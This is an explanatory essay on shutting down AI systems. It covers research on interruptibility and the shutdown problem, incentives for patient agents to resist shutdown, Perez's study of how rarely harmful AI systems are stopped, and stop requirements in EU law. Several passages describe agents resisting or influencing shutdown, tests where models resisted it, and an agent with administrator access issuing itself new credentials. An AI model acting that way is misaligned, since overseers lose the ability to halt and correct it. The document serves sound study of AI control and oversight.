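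How interruptions affect what a machine learns depends on its learning method. Some methods rate an action by what the robot actually did next, including what a person forced it to do, so interruptions distort the ratings. Others rate an action by the best available next step, so in the long run interruptions don't affect the ratings. Orseau and Armstrong showed that one common method of the second kind is already safe in this way, and that they could modify a common method of the first kind to make it safe too. The result is encouraging, but it covers only what a machine learns from being interrupted, not what it might do if it can work out in advance that someone may switch it off.

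In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2025) proved that agents meeting some modest-sounding conditions will often try to stop someone from pressing the shutdown button, or try to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. An agent that prefers staying on to being shut down, or the reverse, has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. A large reward for being shut down does not solve this, because the agent may then try to get itself shut down.

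The patience that makes an agent good at long projects also gives it more reason to protect itself from shutdown. Suppose an agent produces 10 units of value a day and values each day at 90 per cent of the day before. Its whole future is worth 100 units to it, so it would give up as many as 5 units to remove a 5 per cent risk of immediate shutdown. If it values each day at 99 per cent of the day before, its future is worth 1,000 units, and it would give up as many as 50 to remove the same risk.

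No finite penalty for ignoring a stop command guarantees that an agent will obey it. An agent that loses 1,000 points for ignoring the command would still ignore it to complete a task worth 1,001. Benavoli and colleagues, whose proof Perez describes, conclude that the stop command has to rank above every other goal, however valuable.

These results concern idealised agents, and today's language models do not calculate expected values so neatly. Some models have still resisted shutdown in controlled tests, but the scenarios were artificial and cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

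The practical way to stop an agent is to use a control the model cannot reach, such as revoking its credentials. The model can still generate text about continuing, but it cannot use the revoked credentials. This protection depends on how tightly the agent's permissions are limited, because an agent with an administrator's account may be able to issue itself new credentials.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

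Perez examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI and found that the system was not stopped in 972 of them, or about 80 per cent. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from automatic cut-offs inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators and courts.

The 80 per cent figure is not a failure rate for stop buttons. Perez counted a withdrawal as a stop only if it came before the harm was complete, and many of the incidents involve deepfakes or false information, which can do their damage before anyone can react. The database also contains only reported incidents, so it may miss cases where someone stopped a system early enough to prevent harm.

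Two language models from rival companies classified the incidents independently. Their classifications matched in 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements with rules fixed in advance and judged the hardest cases himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had matched, and changed five. The finding that most incidents involved no stop is probably reliable, but the finer classifications are less so.

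Perez also looked at what was missing in the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but did not exist. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of them, and technology in the other 126. Among the most autonomous systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, which is too few to support any conclusion about software agents.

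### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven include a binding requirement to stop a system or be able to stop it. This total understates what the law requires, because 13 of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, and another 12 are international instruments, technical standards and company policies, few of which could bind anyone. All seven are among the other 15.

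The limited scope of those seven is a bigger concern. Only three, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four mainly deal with suspending a service or its use. None of the 40 provides for a halt at several places at once, which an agent spread over several companies may need.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their makers must design them so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. Under a separate article, an organisation that has reason to think even correct use of such a system may present a risk must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

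The Act does not define a safe state, which is a serious omission for software agents. If the factory's steel-buying agent were classed as high-risk, a button that ended its process might well satisfy Article 14 even if a hundred lorries of unwanted steel were still on their way. The Act also gives no public authority the power to press the button. Regulators can order a company to withdraw or disable a system, but that takes longer.

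Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to stop the system. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, becomes its legal provider. The original maker may still run the model, but it owes the new provider only information and technical help, mainly so the new provider can show that the system complies with the Act.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

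Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then, because systems are classified mainly by their purpose. An agent that writes ordinary business software would not normally count as high-risk, even if it could delete a company's records. For the agents that do count, the delay gives regulators time to require makers to demonstrate the stop in a test. This would partly answer Green's criticism of laws that assume human oversight works. A test of a purchasing agent could begin with orders already placed and payments already scheduled, and measure how many the overseer can still cancel after pressing the stop button.
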